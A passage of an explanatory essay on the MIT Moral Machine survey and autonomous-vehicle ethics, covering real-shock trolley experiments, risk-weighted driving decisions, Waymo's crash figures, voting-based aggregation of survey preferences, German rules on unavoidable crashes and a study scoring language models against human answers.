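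Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description, and 66% of them said they would press it. The students who faced the cages had judged ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier, but their judgments did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button. However, students who had been more willing to sacrifice one for the sake of several felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

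The harm may not have seemed entirely real. The students were asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, and their answers averaged 55%. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students had felt very uncomfortable, and that the results stayed the same without the 12 who had been completely certain.

Students' answers to the imaginary dilemmas predicted what they said about imaginary mice but not what they did with real ones, and the researchers treated this as a difference between the two situations. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the groups differ. Bostyn and Roets accept this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019) and say their study was much too small to test the difference directly.

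Bostyn and his colleagues later ran a larger version with human volunteers and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants, who could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest", but it was stronger than what the mouse experiment had found.

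The second study varied the gender of the people at risk, and this had no significant effect on what participants did. That result is more consistent with the 97.9% who wanted cars to treat men and women equally than with the 87.7% who saved women when they had to choose. The comparison is loose, because a brief shock is far less serious than death and participants also had to consider the difference in the number of people at risk.

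Each participant made the choice twice, and watched the volunteers receive the first shock before choosing again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One told Bostyn they had deliberately reversed their first choice. Another spared the single person because the other two at least had each other. The Moral Machine's visitors could not act on either reason, since its characters had no past and the site did not show whether victims could comfort each other.

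These experiments compare what people say they would do with what they do, whereas the Moral Machine asked what a car should do. Someone who can't bring herself to press a button may still think a machine should. So the experiments are a reason not to treat answers about crashes as predictions of behaviour, but they don't show that people misreported their moral views.

### Slight leanings and settled views

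Awad and colleagues leave open whether the different methods measure one stable set of preferences or "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". The evidence suggests that the answer varies by factor. The preference for saving more people is the most settled, since people showed it in forced choices, when they could choose equal treatment, and when they used sliders.

Answers on gender, fitness and status differ because people are answering different questions. A lifeguard who sees a man and a woman drowning at the same distance may swim to the woman first and still object, without changing her mind, if her employer writes "women first" into the rescue manual. Moral Machine participants were asked about single cases, while Bigman and Gray asked about rules. Anyone programming a car is writing rules, so answers about rules are more relevant, even if some people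 give them partly because they sound respectable.

The way a question is asked seems to affect people's answers most when the question is about age. Researchers can report that a large majority wants cars to ignore age or that most people want cars to save the child, depending on how they describe the alternative. To find out whether people have a stable view, researchers would need to ask the same large sample several versions of the question, show participants where their answers conflict, and ask which answers they still accept.

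## Do crash dilemmas describe the ethical choices in driving?

Even if people had a stable view about whether to spare a child or an elderly person, that view would help carmakers only if cars make choices of that kind. Many engineers and philosophers think cars don't, or do so too rarely for the question to deserve much attention. To judge whether they are right, we need to know how an autonomous vehicle decides what to do.

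### How the car decides

An autonomous vehicle repeats the same steps many times a second. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners gather data, and its software estimates what each nearby object is and how it is moving. The software then predicts where the objects may go in the next few seconds, compares the paths the car could take and picks one. In some newer systems, a single neural network does several of these steps together.

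Every step in a driving decision involves guesswork. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car whose software is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that no other vehicle is in the car's blind spot. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance that somebody runs out, compared with a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot. But whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each collision would be and on whether the car could slow down instead.

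Goodall takes a fuller example from a patent that Google received in 2015. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but also carry some risks. The patent assigns each bad event a magnitude and multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
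|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the view from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
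| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall notes that these magnitudes are only examples and that a real system might use others. Engineers can check the probabilities against experience, but not how large the magnitudes should be, so setting them can involve a moral choice. A bystander would see only a car waiting behind a truck. In this table, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns. Because the pedestrian is so unlikely to appear, the turn still counts for more than seven times as much as all four collision risks combined.

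A car that has learned to drive from examples may have no such table to inspect. Its makers still influence these trade-offs through the examples they choose and the results they reward in training.

### Risk instead of certain death

The Moral Machine left out almost all of this, since its car had only two possible paths and every outcome was certain.

Goodall describes a child who runs into the road in front of a car about to enter a tunnel. In the trolley version, the car must either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. A real car might brake and swerve as far as it could without touching the wall, so that the child might survive by moving just far enough. This divides the danger between the child and the passenger, while each option in the trolley version puts all of it on one of them.

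Certainty about the outcome of a crash can also affect which person it seems right to protect. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times more likely to die in a crash than a 20-year-old. If something similar is true of pedestrians, a car designed to minimise deaths would have a reason to steer away from the older person. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare the younger person, but every collision was fatal, so older people's greater frailty couldn't influence their answers. We don't know how many would have chosen differently if the younger person had been likely to survive with a broken leg.

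Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a more general objection in 2016, which Nyholm restates in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). People who program cars have to assess risks, and Nyholm and Smids argued that this differs in kind from deciding what to do when the outcome is known. A principle that works when the outcome is known may therefore be no guide when it is uncertain.

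Goodall's discussion of the value of a life supports them. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million when comparing safety improvements. This doesn't mean someone may pay $9.4 million to kill a person, and most people wouldn't use the figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the weight a car gives to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If he is right, we can't learn how to treat a one-in-a-million risk just by scaling down our answer about a death that is certain.

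### Choices before the emergency

In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recounts working with automotive engineers at Stanford who wanted to know how a car should approach a crosswalk. He had expected to discuss how a car should choose between its passengers and pedestrians. The crosswalk question seemed easy to him until he considered speed. A car moving faster than walking pace can't be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants to travel everywhere at walking pace.

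A rough calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose a car on a dry road can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. Once the brakes act, it needs just under 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and nearly 14 metres from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time, while the faster one is still doing about 40 km/h when it reaches her. The decision about how fast the car should drive past parked vehicles therefore affects her survival more than any rule about whom to hit.

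Unlike a human driver, an engineer may make this decision for thousands of cars. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Even small changes in how cars accelerate and brake could greatly affect pollution if they applied to every car in a country.

Engineers can't avoid these decisions by having cars copy human drivers. Himmelreich cites a Portland study in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned from those drivers might learn to do the same.

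Himmelreich concludes that extreme situations are "a distraction". This goes further than his examples justify. They show that everyday choices deserve more attention, but a carmaker still has to decide what its cars will do when a collision is unavoidable.

### Can engineers design the dilemma away?

Engineers often answer that a well-designed car will never face the dilemma. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports this view from David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. He says that journalists and philosophers discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten, but engineers don't, because they design the car so that it never reacts too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also rejects the dilemma as unrealistic.

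Some philosophers agree. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports Himmelreich's argument that the dilemma rarely arises, because a car slow enough to control its path can probably avoid the crash, and one moving too fast to avoid it probably has too little control over whom it hits. Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the physics of vehicles resolves the dilemma, because the best response is always the best emergency stop the car can make. Her argument assumes working brakes, which the Moral Machine's car didn't have.

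Twohig describes what engineers aim for, but other road users can defeat that aim. In one of Keeling's examples, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Braking may well be right, but a rule to always brake in lane is itself a moral choice, because it leaves the danger with whoever is already in the car's path.

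In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) defends such a rule on moral grounds. He argues that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone if this would put others at risk, even if we think it right to turn the trolley in the classic case. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, which is a better defence than denying that the choice exists.

### What the fleets' crashes show

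Waymo (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026, its driverless cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. The comparison counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

Newer figures from Waymo cover about 271 million miles through the end of June. They show 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the company would expect from human drivers, a 95% reduction. That implies roughly three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

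These are the company's own numbers, although Slotkin (2026) notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold on country roads.

An earlier analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo reported 96% fewer crashes with injuries at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results support the engineers' view that cars save far more lives by avoiding collisions than they could by choosing well between victims.

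However, we can't tell from the results how often a car faces a real dilemma. Crash statistics record who was hurt, but not whether the car could have hurt somebody else instead. There were also only about three serious crashes, so even by studying each one closely, we would learn little about how common dilemmas will be once such cars are widespread.

Caution can also cause problems for other people. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across a third of the city. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, so cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights on while other drivers honked and steered around them. None of the cars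 crashed, and no one was injured. Waymo had decided in advance that a car in doubt should stop and ask, which seems sensible, but the decision also affected people who had never ordered a taxi.

### Who is responsible for the crash?

The dilemma also begins too late to show why anyone is in danger. Nassim JafariNaimi, who also proposed treating values as hypotheses, argues in *Our Bodies in the Trolley’s Path* (2017) that supporters of self-driving cars present some deaths as a necessary sacrifice for the technology. She wants concern for people killed on the roads to lead to rethinking transport and city design, with attention to why some groups face more danger than others.

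Suppose a bus stop is across a busy road from a housing estate, and the nearest crossing is a ten-minute walk away. In the Moral Machine, a resident running for the bus would be a jaywalker, and visitors were less likely to spare jaywalkers. Visitors couldn't choose to build a crossing or lower the speed limit. Nyholm reports that the novelist Dorothy Allison rejected similar limits in a dilemma where a single lifeboat can reach either five people or one. She refused to choose and asked why there weren't more lifeboats.

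That is a good question, but it doesn't settle what to do in the meantime, since a car will have to drive past the bus stop for years before the council builds anything. Part of JafariNaimi's criticism is also too broad. Nyholm reports her complaint that trolley cases force a "utilitarian" framing on ethics, in which only numbers count. He replies that Foot and Thomson used the cases to defend distinctions that utilitarians reject. The complaint fits the Moral Machine a little better, because that project turned moral judgements into weights, though the number of lives saved was only one of its nine factors.

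Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility. When students ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the footbridge, teachers usually tell them to ignore the law and say what would be right. After a real crash, one of the first things people ask is who was responsible.

Nyholm describes three early cases. In 2016 an experimental Google car caused a collision with a bus. Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to improve how its software predicted the behaviour of buses. Later that year a man died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a white truck that its sensors hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. Tesla denied responsibility. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber offered her family a financial settlement.

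The Google car failed at prediction and the Tesla failed at perception. Nyholm's account does not suggest that either car weighed one victim against another. The Tesla case also raises the question of how a carmaker and a driver should share responsibility when the car does much of the driving but the driver is supposed to supervise. The Moral Machine's scenarios had no supervising driver, and its visitors never judged the manufacturer.

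In *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) argues that the project helped to shift debate away from shared responsibility, and that the questionnaire's design made this foreseeable. The project's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", does direct attention to the car. But the experiment can't have started the shift by itself. Nyholm quotes a 2015 *Washington Post* headline about driverless cars and "the creepy trolley problem", published the year before the website opened.

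Responsibility can also affect who should bear the danger. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who argue that someone who recklessly created a danger may be more liable to suffer the harm. The Moral Machine allowed for this only crudely, by having some pedestrians cross against the signal.

### Keeling's defence of unrealistic cases

Keeling argues that trolley cases could be relevant even if no car ever faces one. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but we can still use the law to predict roughly how the pressure of a real gas changes when we heat it. Similarly, a trolley case might show how one feature of an action affects whether the action is right, even if real cases have many other features.

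Keeling uses this approach to test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an autonomous vehicle brakes, the motorcycle will kill several pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save them. A car programmed only to minimise total harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and that the difference between doing harm and allowing it therefore matters. If he is right, we can learn something about real driving from a crash that will probably never happen. Goodall gives a similar example, although he wants researchers to move beyond trolley cases. If a car designed to maximise safety had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair.

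Keeling's reply to the objection about risk relies on a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. In one world the pedestrian steps into the road, and in another she stays on the pavement. For each action, the car calculates its expected utility:

Expected utility = Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to world i, and u(xᵢ) is how good or bad the action's outcome would be in that world. The car multiplies the two for each world, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. Keeling argues that trolley cases help us decide what belongs in u, such as harm, fairness or the difference between killing and letting die. We have to decide this whether or not the outcome is certain, so risk doesn't make the cases irrelevant.

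This answers the claim that we can learn nothing about risky choices from trolley cases. But some moral questions arise only because there is risk, such as whether a cyclist has agreed to a danger or gains anything from it. We can't learn how much these questions matter from a case in which everyone's fate is known. Keeling accepts that trolley cases can't provide the whole answer.

His defence also gives the Moral Machine little support. He agrees with critics that programmers shouldn't build crash rules directly from trolley cases, partly because a real car may not detect how many people are involved. He also denies that public preferences alone determine how cars should behave. He would rather use the principles that philosophers draw from trolley cases to inform value-sensitive design.

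### The statistical trolley problem

The MIT researchers have a different reply, which doesn't depend on imaginary crashes. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, start from the uncontroversial aim that autonomous cars should save lives, which leaves the harder question of whose lives to save. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Azim Shariff describes a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If the car keeps slightly closer to the bicycle lane, it is a little less likely to hit another vehicle and a little more likely to hit a cyclist. This hardly matters on any one journey, but over millions it changes who dies. The team calls this the "statistical trolley problem".

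Suppose engineers have to decide how much room a car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist. Leaving more room moves the car away from the cyclist but closer to oncoming traffic. The numbers below are invented, and show how many deaths each policy would cause over 100 million overtakings.

| Lane position (invented figures) | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 3 | 1 | 4 |
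| Further out | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If cars moved further out when overtaking cyclists, two fewer cyclists would die, but one more passenger would. A passenger's risk of dying in a single overtaking would rise from one in 100 million to two in 100 million, which nobody would notice.

The example keeps the central conflict of the dilemma. Some people will die under either policy, the engineers have to choose in advance, and protecting one group endangers the other. If the outer position killed three passengers instead of two, both policies would cause four deaths, and the engineers would have to decide entirely on grounds other than the number of deaths.

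Engineers who program a car to pass a cyclist don't choose a victim. They don't know who will die, or whether the cyclist is a doctor or a thief, so most of the personal characteristics in the Moral Machine's dilemmas are irrelevant. There are also more than two options. The car could wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would take longer, or the city could build a separate cycle path.

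The example also raises questions of fairness that the Moral Machine's scenarios mostly left out. Goodall recommends asking whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, and whether the decision-makers gain from other people's exposure. The passenger gets a ride in return for her risk, while the cyclist gets nothing. The company earns money from the passenger, so it has a reason to protect her first. Nyholm reports that a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's cars would put their occupants first, and had to retract the statement after an outcry. A company could similarly favour its passengers without announcing it, by programming its cars to pass 20 centimetres closer to cyclists.

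Goodall describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and towards the small car to reduce the overall danger. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars would have slightly more, without being asked. If poorer people tend to drive smaller cars, they would bear more of the risk.

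Real engineers wouldn't have figures as clear as those in the table. Suppose a company tried each position 100 million times, and three cyclists died with the car in one position and one died with it in the other. Even if the positions were equally dangerous to cyclists, four deaths would split at least that unevenly more than 60% of the time. The company would have to rely on simulations, near misses and minor crashes, and outsiders would need the same data to check its decision.

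Published results already differ between groups. Slotkin reports that over 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84% fewer crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had. This difference doesn't show that the software favours pedestrians, because cyclists share the road with cars and may run into them in ways no software could prevent. But if a different lane position would protect cyclists better and leave passengers somewhat worse off, the company has still chosen between cyclists and passengers.

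## Can survey answers be turned into rules for a machine?

The most direct alternative to having the carmaker set the weights in a car's software is to let the public set them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a program that applies the Moral Machine's answers to crashes nobody has voted on. Three of the researchers, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, also wrote the paper that reported the survey.

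Noothigattu and his co-authors began with the problem that philosophers, after centuries of argument, have not agreed on principles an engineer could use. They think a car could still decide by combining people's opinions about particular cases. They intend this only as a last resort, when every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

### From fourteen answers to a crash

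The method has four steps. In the first, people compare pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 each.

In the second step, the program fits a model to each voter. It describes the group in each outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many there are of each of the 20 characters, how many there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a weight for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome a score. People don't always answer consistently, so the model predicts only how likely a voter is to prefer one outcome, x, to another, z:

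P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β is the voter's list of weights, and Φ is a standard statistical function that turns a difference in scores into the probability that the voter chooses x. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 84% if x scores one point more. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

In the third step, the team averages all the voters' weights into a single list. They do this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. In the fourth step, the car uses the averaged weights to score the possible outcomes and chooses the highest-scoring one.

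Suppose that three people have voted and a car must hit either a girl or an elderly man. The numbers are invented.

| Invented voter | Score for sparing the girl | Score for sparing the man | Chance of sparing the girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 0 | 98% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Averaged model | 1.0 | 0.53 | 68% |

The car spares the girl, although two of the three voters lean towards the man. Ana has more influence because her answers are more predictable. That might be fair if she has a firm conviction, but she may be applying a crude rule while Ben and Carla think about each case.

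Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in a model of this kind, the outcome with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all the options alike and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Most familiar voting rules meet both conditions, so the theorem seems to remove the need to argue for one over another. But it applies to the averaged model, which has already replaced the disagreement between Ana, Ben and Carla with one imaginary voter who wavers. If the three had each voted the way they lean, the man would have won.

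The system's reported accuracy is also easy to misread, because it measures only how closely the averaged model matches the individual models. The team generated 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the result of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten, so the averaging loses little of what is in the individual models. The researchers say they couldn't test in the same way whether those models represent the voters, because nobody knows what the real voters would have chosen together.

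The researchers tested the method on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when there were ten features and 74.6% of the time when there were 20. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about half as many comparisons, and the outcomes they compared had more features. The researchers acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individual voters accurately, and they cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters have something in common.

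### What a voter could not say

The visitors could not ask for equal treatment, and the model has further restrictions. None of its 23 numbers represents whether the car swerves, so the choices of a visitor who always kept the car on course, whoever was in front of it, would look erratic.

Adding up weights also excludes some ordinary moral views. Being young adds the same amount to a pedestrian's score whether or not she is crossing legally, so the model can't represent someone who would favour the young only when they obey the signal. It also can't represent someone who would save a cat but thinks that no number of cats is worth a human life, because if a cat has any weight, enough cats will outweigh a person.

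Noothigattu and his co-authors chose this simple form to illustrate the approach, and say that richer models are possible. They also acknowledge that their list of features can be disputed. It includes gender and profession, which perhaps shouldn't decide who lives, and leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm.

They are more optimistic about mistakes by visitors who were badly informed or answered in a hurry, and expect much of this error to cancel out. Random mistakes do tend to cancel out across a million people, but a bias that everyone shares would remain. Forcing people to choose between a man and a woman may produce such a bias.

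Their best reply is a project some of the team did with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations, all of whom knew the work. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This answers the complaints about hasty voters and thin data. It also suggests that the method works best for a small group with a shared task, rather than on a website open to anyone. Even in this project, the people who eat the food were represented only by the organisations that feed them.

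### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging can treat a minority badly even if every voter is well informed. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a simplified population of a majority and a minority, where everyone in each group shares the same weights. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree.

Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with the averaged weights as a third arrow between them. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. When the groups nearly agree, this is close to the minority's share of the population. As they move apart, it falls below that share. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

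| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 29.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 25.8% |
| 5 in 6 | 12.5% |

So the minority loses influence when it has the most to disagree about. It is not obvious what averaging should be compared with, however. If the two groups held an ordinary majority vote on each dilemma, the minority would win none of the disputes, so averaging gives it more influence than voting would.

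The more serious problem is that voters can gain by misreporting their views. A minority that exaggerates can pull the average towards itself. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always respond by adjusting its own answers to move the average wherever it wants. Sometimes the two sides never reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

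Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because no car was going to follow their answers. If carmakers used the site to write rules, visitors would have a reason to exaggerate, and they could play as many sessions as they liked. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends and defends the voting method, accepts that such a system would have to guard against lying and repeated voting.

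One remedy is to pick a voter at random for each dilemma and do what she would want. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% wins about 30% of the disputes. But whether a pedestrian lives would then depend on which voter was picked. Even Allan Gibbard, who studied such schemes in the 1970s, called them "unattractive", as Feffer and his co-authors note. They would rather have the groups discuss their disagreement than settle it with a formula.

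### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect voting system would measure only what people want. The residents wanted an entrance camera that would flag strangers, but how strongly they wanted it didn't make it fair to their visitors.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, makes this objection to researchers who use trolley cases as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions and a way of scoring the answers. An image-recognition benchmark works because there is a fact about whether a picture shows a dog. If researchers give a car a high score for matching the Moral Machine's survey answers, they are using survey data as a stand-in for moral facts, and are measuring only how closely the car agrees with some group of people on average.

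He adds that a dilemma couldn't supply right answers anyway, because it has none "by design". Philosophers vary the details of a case until people's intuitions change, then ask what made the difference. On this view, marking a machine right or wrong for its answer to the trolley problem is a category mistake.

This second argument goes too far. Foot was confident that the tram driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge should not frame anybody, and her puzzle depended on both verdicts. Some crash cases also have an answer that hardly anyone disputes. A car that swerved into a pedestrian to save a cat would have made a mistake, and a test that caught it would be useful. LaCroix's argument is stronger for the cases that make up most of the Moral Machine, such as a choice between an athlete and a large man, where the average answer is no evidence that a right answer exists.

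LaCroix grants that the survey would be the right tool if there were no moral facts and public acceptance were the closest we could get, but says that researchers should then describe what they have measured as acceptance, not ethics. The distinction matters because a company could advertise its car as "ethical" if high agreement with a survey became the accepted standard.

The French philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to the voting itself. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises his argument that people settle moral questions by giving reasons and trying to persuade each other, not by counting votes. Visitors to the Moral Machine, he argues, clicked according to their first reaction. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He would also leave such decisions to human drivers, because he thinks that a machine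 isn't a moral agent, so letting it decide breaks the chain of responsibility.

His first point is strong, and the Pittsburgh charity only partly answers it, since its voters knew the subject but still made their comparisons one by one. The proposal to leave decisions to drivers is less helpful, because a driverless taxi has no driver and a person with half a second to react isn't reasoning.

Courts have faced a similar question in negligence cases, where they must decide how a reasonable person would have behaved. English lawyers traditionally picture this person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court said that nobody could establish the answer by calling real passengers as witnesses, even if all of them were reasonable. The court hears evidence about the circumstances and then applies a legal standard. A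 carmaker sued over a death therefore probably couldn't show that its car's behaviour was reasonable by citing the Moral Machine's 40 million responses.

### Rights that a majority can't outvote

The averaged weights also do not account for rights. If most voters would rather save the young, the program lowers every elderly person's score, and no right that person has can offset the reduction.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights on grounds such as sex, birth or "other status". A government that approved cars programmed to hit the older of two people would have difficulty reconciling that decision with the equal protection of their lives, however many citizens had asked for it.

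A car that always brakes in its lane doesn't give everyone an equal chance either. But it doesn't endanger anyone because of their age, and no one can know in advance that they will always be the one to lose.

### Where the German rules follow the public

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017, before the Moral Machine's results came out. Rules 7 and 9 deal with unavoidable crashes, and Awad and colleagues compare them with what visitors to the Moral Machine chose.

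| Preference in the Moral Machine | Rules 7 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Agree, since human life takes priority over animals |
| More people over fewer | Allow general programming to reduce injuries, but forbid offsetting victims against one another |
| Young over old, women over men, fit over large | Forbid any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution |
| Higher status over lower | Presumably forbid it as a personal feature, though status is not among the examples |
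| Pedestrians over passengers | Lean the same way, since those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |

The second row looks contradictory, but it may make sense if we separate decisions made long before a crash from decisions made during one. A company that moves its cars slightly further from cyclists so that fewer people die overall is reducing injuries in general. A car that swerves into one bystander to save two others is offsetting identifiable victims. The Moral Machine covered only the second kind of decision, so its respondents' strong preference for saving more people is less useful to a German regulator than it seems.

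The clearest conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues say that a government that refuses to give children special protection should be ready to explain why, and should expect an outcry the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They don't say that Germany should change its rule. This is a sensible use of a survey, because a minister can learn from it which decisions will need defending and still make them.

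The conflict over gender is weaker than it appears in the table, because Bigman and Gray's participants overwhelmingly chose equal treatment when they had that option. Rule 9 may therefore be closer to what people want on gender than the crash choices were.

The rules would also leave little for the voting system to decide. If it may not distinguish between people by their personal features, it must treat 18 of its 20 characters simply as people. Rule 7 already covers the other two, the dog and the cat. The public could still have a say about numbers, passengers and jaywalkers, within any limits set by law.

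### Did the researchers keep to their position?

The MIT team says policymakers should know public opinion but needn't obey it. LaCroix reports that Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. This is hard to accept without qualification, because the voting paper says the Moral Machine's data can be used "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions", and claims that the resulting system can arguably make credible decisions about crashes.

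Noothigattu and colleagues posted their voting paper in September 2017, before the survey results were published and while the website was still collecting answers. They describe its conference version as the first publication to use the data. So three of the survey's authors had already proposed automating decisions with the data when they told policymakers that they needn't follow it. LaCroix mistakenly believes that the voting paper appeared a month after the survey results, which would make it look like an afterthought.

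The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, since the program is supposed to act only in cases the law does not cover. But in those cases public opinion would make the decision, not just inform it, and nobody could overrule it. "Society" in the paper means the people who answered the survey, who on this website were mostly young men.

### Scoring language models by their distance from people

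Researchers have since turned the survey into a test for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) examined whether bigger models give more humanlike answers. He tested 75 configurations, counting different sizes, versions and modes of the same model separately. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training.

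Most of the models answered 10,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's nine factors. Those that work through a problem at length before answering were slower, and did 5,000. From the answers Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model, just as the MIT team had done for people, and measured how far they were from the human ones:

D = √Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)²

Here mₖ is the model's AMCE for factor k and hₖ is the human one. A model that matched the human averages on all nine factors would have a distance of zero.

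Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. The pattern remained when Takemoto allowed for differences between model families. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but he warns against reading much into this because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

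Size explained only about half of the variation in distance, and he had to rely on published estimates of size for commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Still, the trend is clear enough to be interesting. Developers probably didn't train most of these models on crash dilemmas, so the larger ones have probably picked up more of what people tend to say about such dilemmas.

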